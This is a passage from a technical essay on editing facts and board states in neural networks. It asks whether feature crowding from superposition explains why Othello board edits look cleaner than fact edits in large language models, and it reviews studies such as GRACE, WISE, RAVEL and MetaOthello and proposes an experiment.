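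An editor using a dictionary can miss information in several ways. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with a feature for words that begin with S. This feature stays inactive on "short", where a feature for that word carries the first-letter information instead, so removing only the general feature would miss this case. In GPT-2 Small, a single yes-or-no property about the order of names in a sentence is spread across at least ten dictionary features, and an editor would have to find all of them.

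Dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of each activation. Marks and colleagues keep this remainder as a separate error term. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the performance of their circuit model dropped severely, so the remainder contains information the network needs. It may also contain some of the information an editor wants to remove, and editing the dictionary's features would leave that information in place.

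### Storing facts separately

The most direct way to protect existing weights is not to change them. GRACE stores each edit as a pair of vectors, a key and a value, next to one layer of the model. If a new input's activation is close enough to a stored key, the layer outputs the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as before. WISE copies part of the model's feed-forward weights, edits the copy, and uses a routing rule to choose between the original and the copy for each prompt.

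New facts then can't overwrite old ones in the original weights, but overlap can still cause lookup mistakes. If GRACE applies an edit only to activations very close to a stored key, it will miss rewordings of the question, but if it allows more distant activations, questions about similar subjects will trigger the edit. Routing rules involve the same tradeoff.

Yang and colleagues included both methods in their tests with 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

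| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 21.8 | 26.2 | 78.1 |
| WISE | 43.6 | 42.3 | 61.6 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

GRACE has the best neighbourhood score, but mainly because it changes so little. If a model treats the edited subjects and their neighbours alike, efficacy and the neighbourhood score add up to about 100. The sum is 175.6 for FisherEdit but 99.9 for GRACE, so by this test GRACE's edits hardly distinguish the target from its neighbours. The GRACE and WISE results are baselines from a paper introducing a competing method, and the two may have been tuned less carefully than that method. But GRACE also did badly in the stricter tests of *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

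Separate storage also takes more space. If each GRACE entry consists of a key and a value with 4,096 numbers each, one fact takes 8,192 numbers. Storing 10,000 facts then takes 82 million numbers, only about 1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. By comparison, at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model can store all five facts of an invented biography in about 24 parameters. Ordinary storage is so compact because facts share weights, and a method that gives every fact its own vectors loses this advantage.

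A network can also be trained so that its features share fewer neurons. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this without adding connections. Their network receives 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four, and must answer "true" if all four inputs in at least one group are true. With eight hidden neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. They then split every neuron in two, gave each half a different part of the inputs, and removed the weakest connections to keep the number of connections the same. After further training, accuracy was 99.4% when the split kept each group together and 88.7% when the split was random.

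Random splits help because they separate groups more often than they break up all the useful connections. Each new neuron receives half of the inputs, so it has about a 1/16 chance of receiving all four members of a given group. With 16 neurons, an average of about one neuron receives the whole group. The chance that a neuron receives all eight inputs from two groups is only about 1/256, so the expected number of neurons where a given pair of groups meets in full drops from 8 to about 1/16. But chance leaves some groups without any neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may be why the random split does worse than the deliberate one.

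The number of nonzero weights stays the same, but the layer has twice as many neurons and must also record which connections exist. Kong and colleagues showed that extra neurons reduce interference, but they did not test transformers, and they did not edit their networks to see whether the extra neurons make edits cleaner. The best results required knowing the groups in advance, and nobody has a list of such groups for the facts in a language model. With eight neurons, the benefit levelled off at around 16 groups, or two per neuron, whereas the model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on 10 million biographies had about 120 people per neuron.

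## What happens to overlap as models grow

Kong and colleagues reduced interference by giving a small network more neurons for the same task. A larger language model also has more neurons, but it learns more facts and concepts too, so its features don't necessarily overlap less. Whether they do depends on how fast the number of neurons grows relative to the number of features.

### Five kinds of growth

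A model's size can mean its width, depth or number of parameters. Larger models usually also train on more text and learn more features.

Of these, only width adds dimensions to the residual stream. If the number of features stays the same and their directions are random, the mean squared overlap between two of them is 1/m. Doubling the width halves this and reduces the typical overlap by 29%. For a fact edit, the relevant width is the number of dimensions in the key, which is usually four times m.

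Adding layers doesn't widen the residual stream, but more layers write to it, so more features may have to share it. Depth can still help a fact edit, because stored facts can spread over more matrices and attention has more layers in which to combine the parts of a name before the model computes the key it uses to look up facts about that name.

A model's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) estimate that the parameter count grew as width to the power 2.52 in the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide. Halving the mean squared overlap takes 5.7 times as many parameters, and halving the typical overlap takes 33 times as many.

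With more training text, a model of fixed size learns more until its capacity is full but gains no dimensions, so more data alone increases crowding. However, more text about two people with similar names also increases the training pressure to separate their keys.

As a model learns more features along random directions, the total interference on each feature rises, though the overlap between any given two doesn't change. How quickly the number of features grows depends on the kind of feature. An Othello board takes 128 directions however wide the model is, whereas a language model's designers choose how many tokens it has. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have a width of 4,096. The vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens in the first to more than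 128,000 in the second, which raised the number of tokens per dimension from about 8 to 31.

The number of stored facts may grow fastest. If a model stores a fixed number of bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li measured, ten times as many parameters can store ten times as many facts. Each hidden neuron has about 2m weights, so the number of facts per neuron rises with the width m, here by a factor of 2.5. In a larger model, two unrelated keys can therefore overlap less while an edit's total spillover increases.

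### Overlaps between facts in larger models

Hu and colleagues make the most direct case that superposition weakens as models grow. They measured whitened overlap, the share of an edit that spills from one key onto another, in three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (1 to 6.9 billion parameters) and two of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion). Within each family, where models share an architecture and training text, the kurtosis of the overlaps tended to rise with size, which they interpret as weaker superposition.

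Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution:

kurtosis = average of (p − mean)⁴ / variance²

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values lie far from the rest. It doesn't measure how large the overlaps are, because multiplying every overlap by ten multiplies both the numerator (the fourth central moment) and the denominator (the squared variance) by 10,000, which leaves the result unchanged.

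In GPT-J's first layer, 128 test facts give 16,256 overlaps, counting each pair in both directions, and 14 of these are 1.00. If the others follow a normal distribution around zero, the kurtosis of the whole set is about 78 when their standard deviation is 0.05 and about 930 when it is 0.01. In this case, a higher kurtosis does go with smaller typical overlaps. But nearly all of the kurtosis comes from the 14 large values, which belong to the pairs that should most worry someone editing the model. If a better model also separated those pairs, the kurtosis would drop to 3, which would look like much stronger superposition.

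The overlaps themselves are better evidence. In the first layer, they cluster more tightly around zero as models grow. Hu and colleagues list the 20 largest overlaps for four models, and the twentieth is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. GPT-2 Large is only 1.7 times as wide as GPT-2 Small, which alone would reduce chance overlaps by 23%, so training must also separate some of these names better.

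Other overlaps in the same lists grow with size:

| Edited subject and other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom of Afghanistan, Afghanistan | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Croatia, Independent State of Croatia | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000, Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.35 or less | 0.07 or less |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.07 or less |

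The larger models separate the product names, which end in different numbers, but not the country names, which end in the same word. GPT-J's overlap for the country names has to be 1.00 because its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, but this overlap also rises with model size within the GPT-2 family.

Model editors avoid the first layer, and kurtosis is lower in later layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is stronger there, because later layers represent sparser, more abstract features. But kurtosis may instead fall because attention adds the rest of each name, which should stop names with the same ending from having identical keys. Removing those extreme overlaps would lower the kurtosis and make edits cleaner.

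The Llama-2 models also have lower kurtosis than smaller models of the other two families. Hu and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the tokeniser may contribute. Llama-2's vocabulary is about 18,000 tokens smaller than GPT-2's, so it may split names into shorter pieces, and more names would then end in the same token. This could lower kurtosis by making large overlaps more common. If a small share q of the overlaps are equally large and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is about 1/q, which falls as q rises. The comparison between families therefore can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and vocabulary. Hu and colleagues also edited only GPT-J, so their results don't show whether edits to larger models have fewer side effects.

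### Why interference persists in wider models

Liu and colleagues explain how interference could shrink with width but never disappear. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with some features occurring much more often than others, and adjusted the weight decay to control how many features the network represented.

With strong weight decay, the network represents only the most frequent features, with little interference, and ignores the rest. Its loss (the average squared error of the reconstruction) is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. How fast the loss falls as the width m grows depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

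To get strong superposition, they reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every feature direction towards length 1. The network then represents all the features, and its errors come from overlap. The squared error grows with the squared overlaps, which are typically about 1/m when the directions are well spread out. The loss therefore also falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, and faster only if the frequencies drop off very steeply. Roughly the m²/2 most frequent features end up nearly perpendicular, while rarer ones overlap more. If language models behave the same way, extra width would make edits to common features cleaner before it helps with rare ones.

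To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the final matrix as the feature's direction. In four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' prediction loss with

L = C/m^a + a constant for each model family and test set

and found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

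Output directions overlap less in wider models, and loss falls with width at nearly the predicted rate, but these fits don't show that reduced interference causes the lower loss. Width, depth and parameter count all increase together in these families, so a formula based on depth or parameter count could fit as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the processing in the transformer layers adds its own loss, which would have to fall at a similar rate for the exponent to be near 1. They didn't study the effect of the amount of training data. The measured overlaps are also weak evidence about how well training arranges the directions, because random directions have the same mean squared overlap of 1/m.

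The view that growth reduces overlap is easier to support for tokens than for stored facts, because the number of tokens changes little within a model family, while the number of stored facts probably rises with model size. Liu and colleagues also note that developers seem to have added mainly depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters, which would do little to reduce overlap in the residual stream. In their experiments, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss at the same width. If this holds for language models, training will tend to fill extra dimensions with more features.

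Stevinson and colleagues tested small classifiers with 6, 30 and 90 classes, increasing the width in proportion so that there were always three classes per dimension. They searched for small changes to the input that would make each network choose the wrong class. The changes they found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92. The wider networks still had interference that an attacker could exploit, because they had more classes to represent.

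It is much harder to tell whether the number of features grows in proportion to width in a language model. Larger models probably represent more features, since they store more information, but dictionary sizes can't show how many more. Researchers choose these sizes, which are several thousand entries for the game models and millions for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even if a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, some of the extra entries may only split existing features.

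### Othello boards in models of different sizes

The Othello board is the same size for every model, so differences in editing between models can't come from the number of squares. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones more than 99%.

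Even the one-layer models had a linear representation of the board. In the eight-layer, eight-head model, a linear probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer, and first-layer accuracy was similar in the one-layer and four-layer models.

Hazineh and colleagues also measured how well edits work. They took a position with two possible moves, let the model process one, and then changed the activations at a single layer so that the probe read the board the other move would have produced. A successful edit should make the model's predictions resemble those it makes after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer model. They worked about as well in a model with four layers and one head. They failed in the one-layer model, so Hazineh and colleagues concluded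 that it has a linear representation of the board but doesn't use it to choose moves.

Overlap is unlikely to explain this failure, because the models differ in depth and number of heads, not width. An edit works only if later layers can turn the altered board into new moves, and a one-layer model has no later layers. Edits near the end of the deeper model probably fail for the same reason. The experiment shows how many layers an effective edit needs. Like the other Othello tests, though, it scores only the predicted moves, so it doesn't show how clean the edit is.

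Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained much larger models on Othello. Their seven models range from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. After training on almost 24 million random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 20,000 games and no earlier training on language, the error rate was 26.8% for GPT-2 and between 34.4% and 37.8% for the three largest models. However, larger versions of the same model made fewer errors. The comparison between different models is uneven, partly because Yuan and Søgaard trained only small added matrices in Llama-2 and Mistral.

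They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without probing individual squares, and reported cosine similarities between 69% and 97% after the mapping. They see this as evidence that the models learn similar boards. However, the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games at least 23% of their top moves were illegal. The activations might match because the models all encode simpler things, such as the latest move or the number of moves so far.

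Yuan and Søgaard report no board edits, although their models would be well suited to testing them. Llama-2's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the board would take up only 0.03 directions per dimension. If board edits in that model were no cleaner than in Othello-GPT, crowding would be unlikely to explain any remaining side effects.

### Fact edits from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Studies of fact editing rarely isolate the effect of size. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), for example, covers 10,000 edits to Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion), but these models come from different families.

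Families can differ greatly at almost the same size. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 zsRE edits to three models and measured their general ability as the average score on five tests, including mathematics and translation:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 25.7 | 18.1 | 47.9 |
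| AlphaEdit | 54.7 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 57.0 | 42.7 | 59.1 |

AlphaEdit largely preserved Llama-3's abilities but ruined Qwen2.5's, while MEMIT did much more damage to Llama-3 than to Qwen2.5. *ALOE* (2026) reports similar variation in how often answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, AlphaEdit scored between 0.33 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ROME scored at most 0.20 on Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method scored at least 0.98 on all three model families tested. Because results differ this much among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparisons across families are weak evidence about the effect of size.

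LocFT-BF is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to a small part of the model, usually one feed-forward matrix. It goes through all the edits repeatedly in small batches instead of finishing each edit before starting the next. It needs much less computation than methods such as AlphaEdit, so Yang and colleagues, who developed it, could apply it to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. After 1,000 zsRE edits, the success rate was at least 98.6% at every size, and the models kept most of their general ability. But success on reworded questions fell from 83.4% in the smallest model to between 65% and 70% in the two largest.

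The decline on reworded questions could mean that edits spread less in larger models, so neighbouring facts might also suffer less. It could also mean that the edited layer was a worse choice for the larger models. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then used the same layer number or the same relative depth in the others. Scores on neighbouring facts would help decide between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues replaced the usual test of unrelated facts with the tests of general ability.

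Size alone doesn't seem to make editing easier. The two strongest competing methods did worse on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the smaller ones, although their settings may have suited the smaller models better.

The largest test made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 99.8%, but only 57.6% on reworded questions, and the model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. A large model can therefore take this many edits without collapsing, but the test doesn't show how many of its other facts changed. The largest model in Li's study of obscure facts was still more than 20 times bigger, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

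## Is crowding the reason board edits are cleaner?

The argument that crowding explains the difference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A clean edit needs little overlap between its target and everything else the network reads.
2. A small game model has room to keep its features apart.
3. A large language model does not.
4. Therefore, board edits are clean and fact edits are not.

The premises are only partly true. Even if they were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because board edits and fact edits differ in much more than crowding. A few experiments vary some of these differences without changing the others, and most of these experiments suggest that crowding is not the main cause.

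### How well the premises hold

When features overlap, editing one also shifts the readings of others, but a shift does no harm unless it exceeds a reading's margin. Davis and colleagues' chess model almost always kept its top choice when they added random vectors of the same length as a successful edit. Edits can also fail without overlap, as they did in a one-layer Othello model.

Othello-GPT has enough dimensions for the features that researchers have looked for. The crowding explanation fits chess less well, because Karvonen's edits mostly produced legal moves even though the probe has more readout directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

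In large language models, crowding is clear only for stored facts, which can far outnumber the neurons. Nobody has a reliable count of the features that share the residual stream.

The claim that board edits are clean is itself uncertain. The Othello and chess experiments show that a board edit rarely causes errors in the next move, but they don't show what happens to the other 63 squares.

### Other differences between the two kinds of edit

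A board edit lasts for one run, while a fact edit applies to every later prompt. If an edit to square C4 were written into one of Othello-GPT's biases, it would apply in every game, which would make it a terrible edit by the standards of fact editing. Yet the edit's direction and the crowding of the layer would be unchanged.

The person editing a board also chooses by hand where the edit applies, without using keys. Where a fact edit applies depends on the subject's key, which may be hard to tell apart from other keys.

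Board editors also have far better information. A program can label all 64 squares in every training position, and the linear probe of Lee and colleagues learns 192 readouts, with 98,304 numbers in total, from these labels. ROME has no comparable list of the facts it should leave unchanged.

A model may store a fact in several places, so an edit to one feed-forward matrix can miss some of them. Board edits in Othello models, by contrast, are usually repeated at several layers. Related facts may also have similar keys because the similarity helps the model predict text, and extra capacity would not remove that overlap.

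### States and associations, activations and weights

Two of these differences are easy to separate, but the usual comparison combines them. It compares board edits that change a current state through activations with fact edits that change a stored association through weights.

| | Activation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Small models: a square in Othello or chess. Language models: the contents of beakers and boxes | Small models: a square changed through a bias, in every game |
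| Stored association | Language models: a city's country or continent | Small models: invented facts. Language models: ROME, MEMIT and their successors |

Editing a state in a language model's activations uses the same method as board editing, but on a different kind of model. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried this with the language models BART and T5, which they fine-tuned on texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists the contents of every beaker and then gives instructions. In one run, the last instruction drained one beaker, and in another run it drained a different one. They then copied the vectors for the words describing the beaker drained in the second run into the same positions in the first run. The model should now treat both beakers as empty and stop generating instructions to pour from, drain or mix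 either of them.

| Generated instructions consistent with | BART before | BART after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited beaker being empty (%) | 21.6 | 64.8 | 40.8 | 84.5 |
| The other drained beaker still being empty (%) | 96.2 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 86.8 |

The edit mostly works, but it also makes the model less reliable about the other beaker. Crowding could explain this, but so could a poor representation of the state before the edit. On a version of the task with instructions written by people, a linear probe identified the contents of only about 75% of beakers, compared with more than 99% of squares in Othello-GPT. These language models learned mostly from general text, while Othello-GPT learned only the game.

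Larger language models may not maintain anything like a board. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then asked about one box. At the last token before the answer, probes detected whether an object was in that box with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes that had to identify which box each object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently collects the contents of one box when the question arrives, so there is no single vector where an editor could change whichever box they chose.

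Tang and colleagues could still edit individual objects. When the text says an object is put in a box, the model marks this at the box's number. Erasing the mark at a few early layers made the model leave out that object but still name the box's other contents. This is a fairly isolated state edit in a 13-billion-parameter model.

Removals behave differently because the model's removal mark is attached to the object alone, not to the object and its box. If the text says to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, the model should still list the hat in Box 3. In tests like this, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object 84% of the time. Erasing the mark at the object's name corrected 66% of these failures at the best layer, but only 24% of failures in which the text removed an object and later put it in another box. A removal affects the wrong box because the model uses a shortcut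 that works as long as every object appears once and the instructions make sense. More dimensions would make room for a better mark, but the model might still use the shortcut.

### Editing a fact without changing weights

Activation edits of stored facts make the opposite comparison, since they keep the large model and its facts but remove the problem of permanent changes. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama2-7B and several kinds of subject, including cities, Nobel laureates and occupations. For example, they ran the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copied part of the vector at the city's name into a run about Paris. If that part holds only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

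They scored each method by averaging how often the target property changed and how often the other properties stayed the same. Copying the whole vector scored about 40%. The best method, which used about 4% of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, scored 60.1% on subjects it had not seen in training and 65.6% on new prompts.

Changing one fact about a subject without affecting the others is hard even when the edit lasts for only one run, so permanent weight changes can't be the whole reason facts are hard to edit cleanly. But the score is also stricter than the definition of a clean edit. If an edit moves Paris from France to Japan, its continent should change too, and this test counts that change as a failure.

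The pattern of failures is more informative than the average. Huang, Wu and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All these properties share one vector at the same token, so the number of features per dimension is the same for every pair. Country and language may overlap because each helps predict the other. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but both are the same kind of number, so the model may process them with the same mechanism. Separation also improved with depth. For edits to a city's country, the share of other properties that stayed the same rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, although the stream has the same width at both layers.

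Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored higher on the same benchmark with Llama3-8B using *HyperDAS*, which trains a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions to edit. Such a powerful editor may insert new information instead of finding what the model already uses, a risk that Sun and colleagues acknowledge and try to limit. *MIB* (2025) also finds that editors can generally separate a city's country, continent and language, though less well in Llama-3 than in the other models it tests.

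The properties are also larger than board features. Sun and colleagues edit 128 dimensions to change one property, and Nanda and colleagues used the same number of directions for the whole Othello board. A square has three possible states, whereas a city can be in any of about two hundred countries. The number of possible values may explain part of the difference in difficulty.

### Two games in one network

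If crowding were the main reason for overlap, a network with room to spare should keep different things apart. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide a test. They trained networks with Othello-GPT's depth and width on 40 million games each, half from one game and half from another. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same legal-move rule, but only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip.
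- DelFlank starts from a different position, removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and allows a move on any empty square next to one of the player's own discs.
- Iago has the rules of Othello, but its tokens stand for different squares.

Two separate boards would need about 250 directions, roughly half of the 512 dimensions. To test whether the networks represent the boards separately, Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe for each game and compared the readout directions for the same square and state. They also searched for a rotation that would align one game's directions with the other's. Because a rotation has so many adjustable numbers, it can align even random directions to a similarity of about 0.68.

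| Othello paired with | Cosine similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The network represents Othello and NoMidFlip boards with almost the same directions, although it has room for two sets. Chawla and colleagues edited boards in one game with vectors from the other game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for DelFlank, so the later layers do use the shared directions.

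The networks trained on NoMidFlip and Iago have the same width and represent the same number of squares, so crowding can't explain why the overlap between each network's two games is 0.95 for NoMidFlip and 0.03 for Iago. A network can use one set of directions for both games when their rules are similar and their tokens are identical, but scrambled tokens lead it to represent the same board in a different orientation.

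Overlap can therefore affect edits even in an uncrowded network, because sharing is useful. An edit to C4 for ordinary Othello also changes C4 for NoMidFlip. This is harmless when the network has identified which game the moves come from, but many openings are legal in both games and lead to different boards. On such an opening, an edit meant only for the Othello board would probably change both. Editing related facts with similar keys causes much the same problem.

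The more often the two games disagree about a square after such an opening, the less similar the network's directions for that square are. At the last layer, the frequency of disagreement explains 95% of the variation in similarity. The feed-forward part of layer 4 computes where the games disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this on to later layers.

Chawla and colleagues could also change which rules the network applies by steering these components. Before the edit, moves legal only in Othello got 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. In a simpler version, they added one vector at layer 5, which made the network follow NoMidFlip's rules more often but barely affected how well a probe could read the board. Choosing the rules is therefore partly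 separable from tracking the board.

A network may not keep every feature available even when it has spare capacity, and an editor can't cleanly change a board that the network has largely stopped representing. Long games that are legal in both Othello and DelFlank are so rare that the network treats them as ordinary Othello. On these games, a DelFlank probe read only 67% of squares correctly, compared with 99% for an Othello probe. Steering the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

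These results come from networks of one width and from equal mixtures of two games. Board edits were judged by legal moves, as in the earlier Othello experiments. The results show that overlap can occur without crowding, but not how much more overlap a crowded network would have.

### Fact edits in a small transformer

A single fact edit can badly damage a small model. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues invented 2,048 entities and arranged them all in three circles, each in a different random order. In each circle, eight relations link every entity to those one to four places away in either direction. This gives 24 relations and 49,152 facts, such as "the second neighbour of entity 5 clockwise in circle I is entity 90". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of them, depending on the circle,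 and its internal vectors formed rings that matched the circles.

They then used ROME to replace a correct answer with a wrong one between one and four places away. Because the circles are independent, an edit in one should not affect the others. The table shows the average effect of these edits on facts from a second circle, which the editing method was supposed to protect. Combined facts require the model to follow two relations in a row. Distortion measures how much the distances between the entities' vectors change.

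| Distance of the new answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Change on combined facts (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | −71.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | −78.7 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | −78.9 | 27.3 |

Nothing about the second circle follows from the edited fact, so these side effects cannot be logical consequences of the edit. Correcting a fact the model had learned wrongly also lowered recall in that circle by about 23 points. Across edits, the distortion explained about 90% of the variance in lost accuracy.

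The model is small, but it may still be crowded, since it has to distinguish 2,048 entities and store many more facts about them. Nishi and colleagues suggest that superposition makes such edits fragile. However, crowding is the same in every row of the table, while the loss in recall rises from 2 points to 75 as the edit has to move the answer farther. Entities one place apart have similar vectors, so replacing one with the other takes a small change. A more distant answer takes a larger change, which does more damage through the same overlaps.

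Large models show a milder version of this effect. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing its answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the ring formed by the model's representations of the months lost its shape, and the more the model's score on a general reasoning test fell.

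By contrast, Garcia and colleagues found that weight edits in a small transformer can be almost perfectly clean. They replaced the layer that stores the facts with a new one built from the complete revised list, rather than adjusting it. When they changed 10% of the facts, their method scored close to perfect on a measure that covers both the edited facts and the ones that should stay the same. Earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% on the same task.

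The new layer still stores many facts in shared weights, so clean edits are possible even when changes are permanent and storage is dense. The advantage comes from knowing every fact in the layer and calculating all of them together. People who edit Othello models also know the full state of the board, but nobody has a complete list of the facts in a language model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

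None of these experiments varies crowding alone. A direct test could use random legal Othello games, so that the rules still determine the right answer, and vary the network's width and the amount of other content it has to track.

The extra content could be more boards. At every step, the network would receive one move on each board and have to predict the legal moves on all of them. This would keep every board in use. If the network needed the other boards only at the end, it could leave their moves at earlier tokens until then, much as CodeLlama seems to do with its boxes. With 124 directions per board, four versions would be especially useful:

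| Width | Boards | Features per dimension | Lowest average of summed squared overlaps per feature | Lowest possible value of the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.087 |
| 512 | 8 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.031 |

The last two networks are equally crowded but differ in width. If their edits have similar total side effects and the two uncrowded networks have almost none, crowding matters as the argument claims. If the narrow network makes many more errors than the wide one, the size of individual overlaps matters more than the number of features per dimension.

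After each edit, a separately trained probe should read every square on every board, at each later layer and again after the next move. Researchers would need to set the edit's strength by a fixed rule, without looking at the predicted moves. Where a legal game leads to the altered board, its readings would show what a successful edit should produce. A very narrow network may play worse, so researchers should compare only squares read correctly before the edit, and vary the number of hidden neurons separately from the width of the residual stream.

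Between games, the same networks could also learn a list of invented code words and their answers. Half of the pairs would be random, and the other half would form families in which similar code words have similar answers. Researchers could then change one answer, either by editing the weights with ROME or by editing the activations at the code word for a single run. After each edit, they would check all the other pairs and all the board squares. Adding more pairs would increase the number of stored facts but not the number of board features in use during a game.

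If crowding is the main cause, activation edits and weight edits should both become cleaner as the network gets wider, and longer lists should make weight edits worse. If permanent changes are the problem, activation edits should stay clean at every width while weight edits keep damaging other pairs. If overlap comes mainly from useful similarities, extra width should reduce damage to random pairs but help little with code words in the same family.
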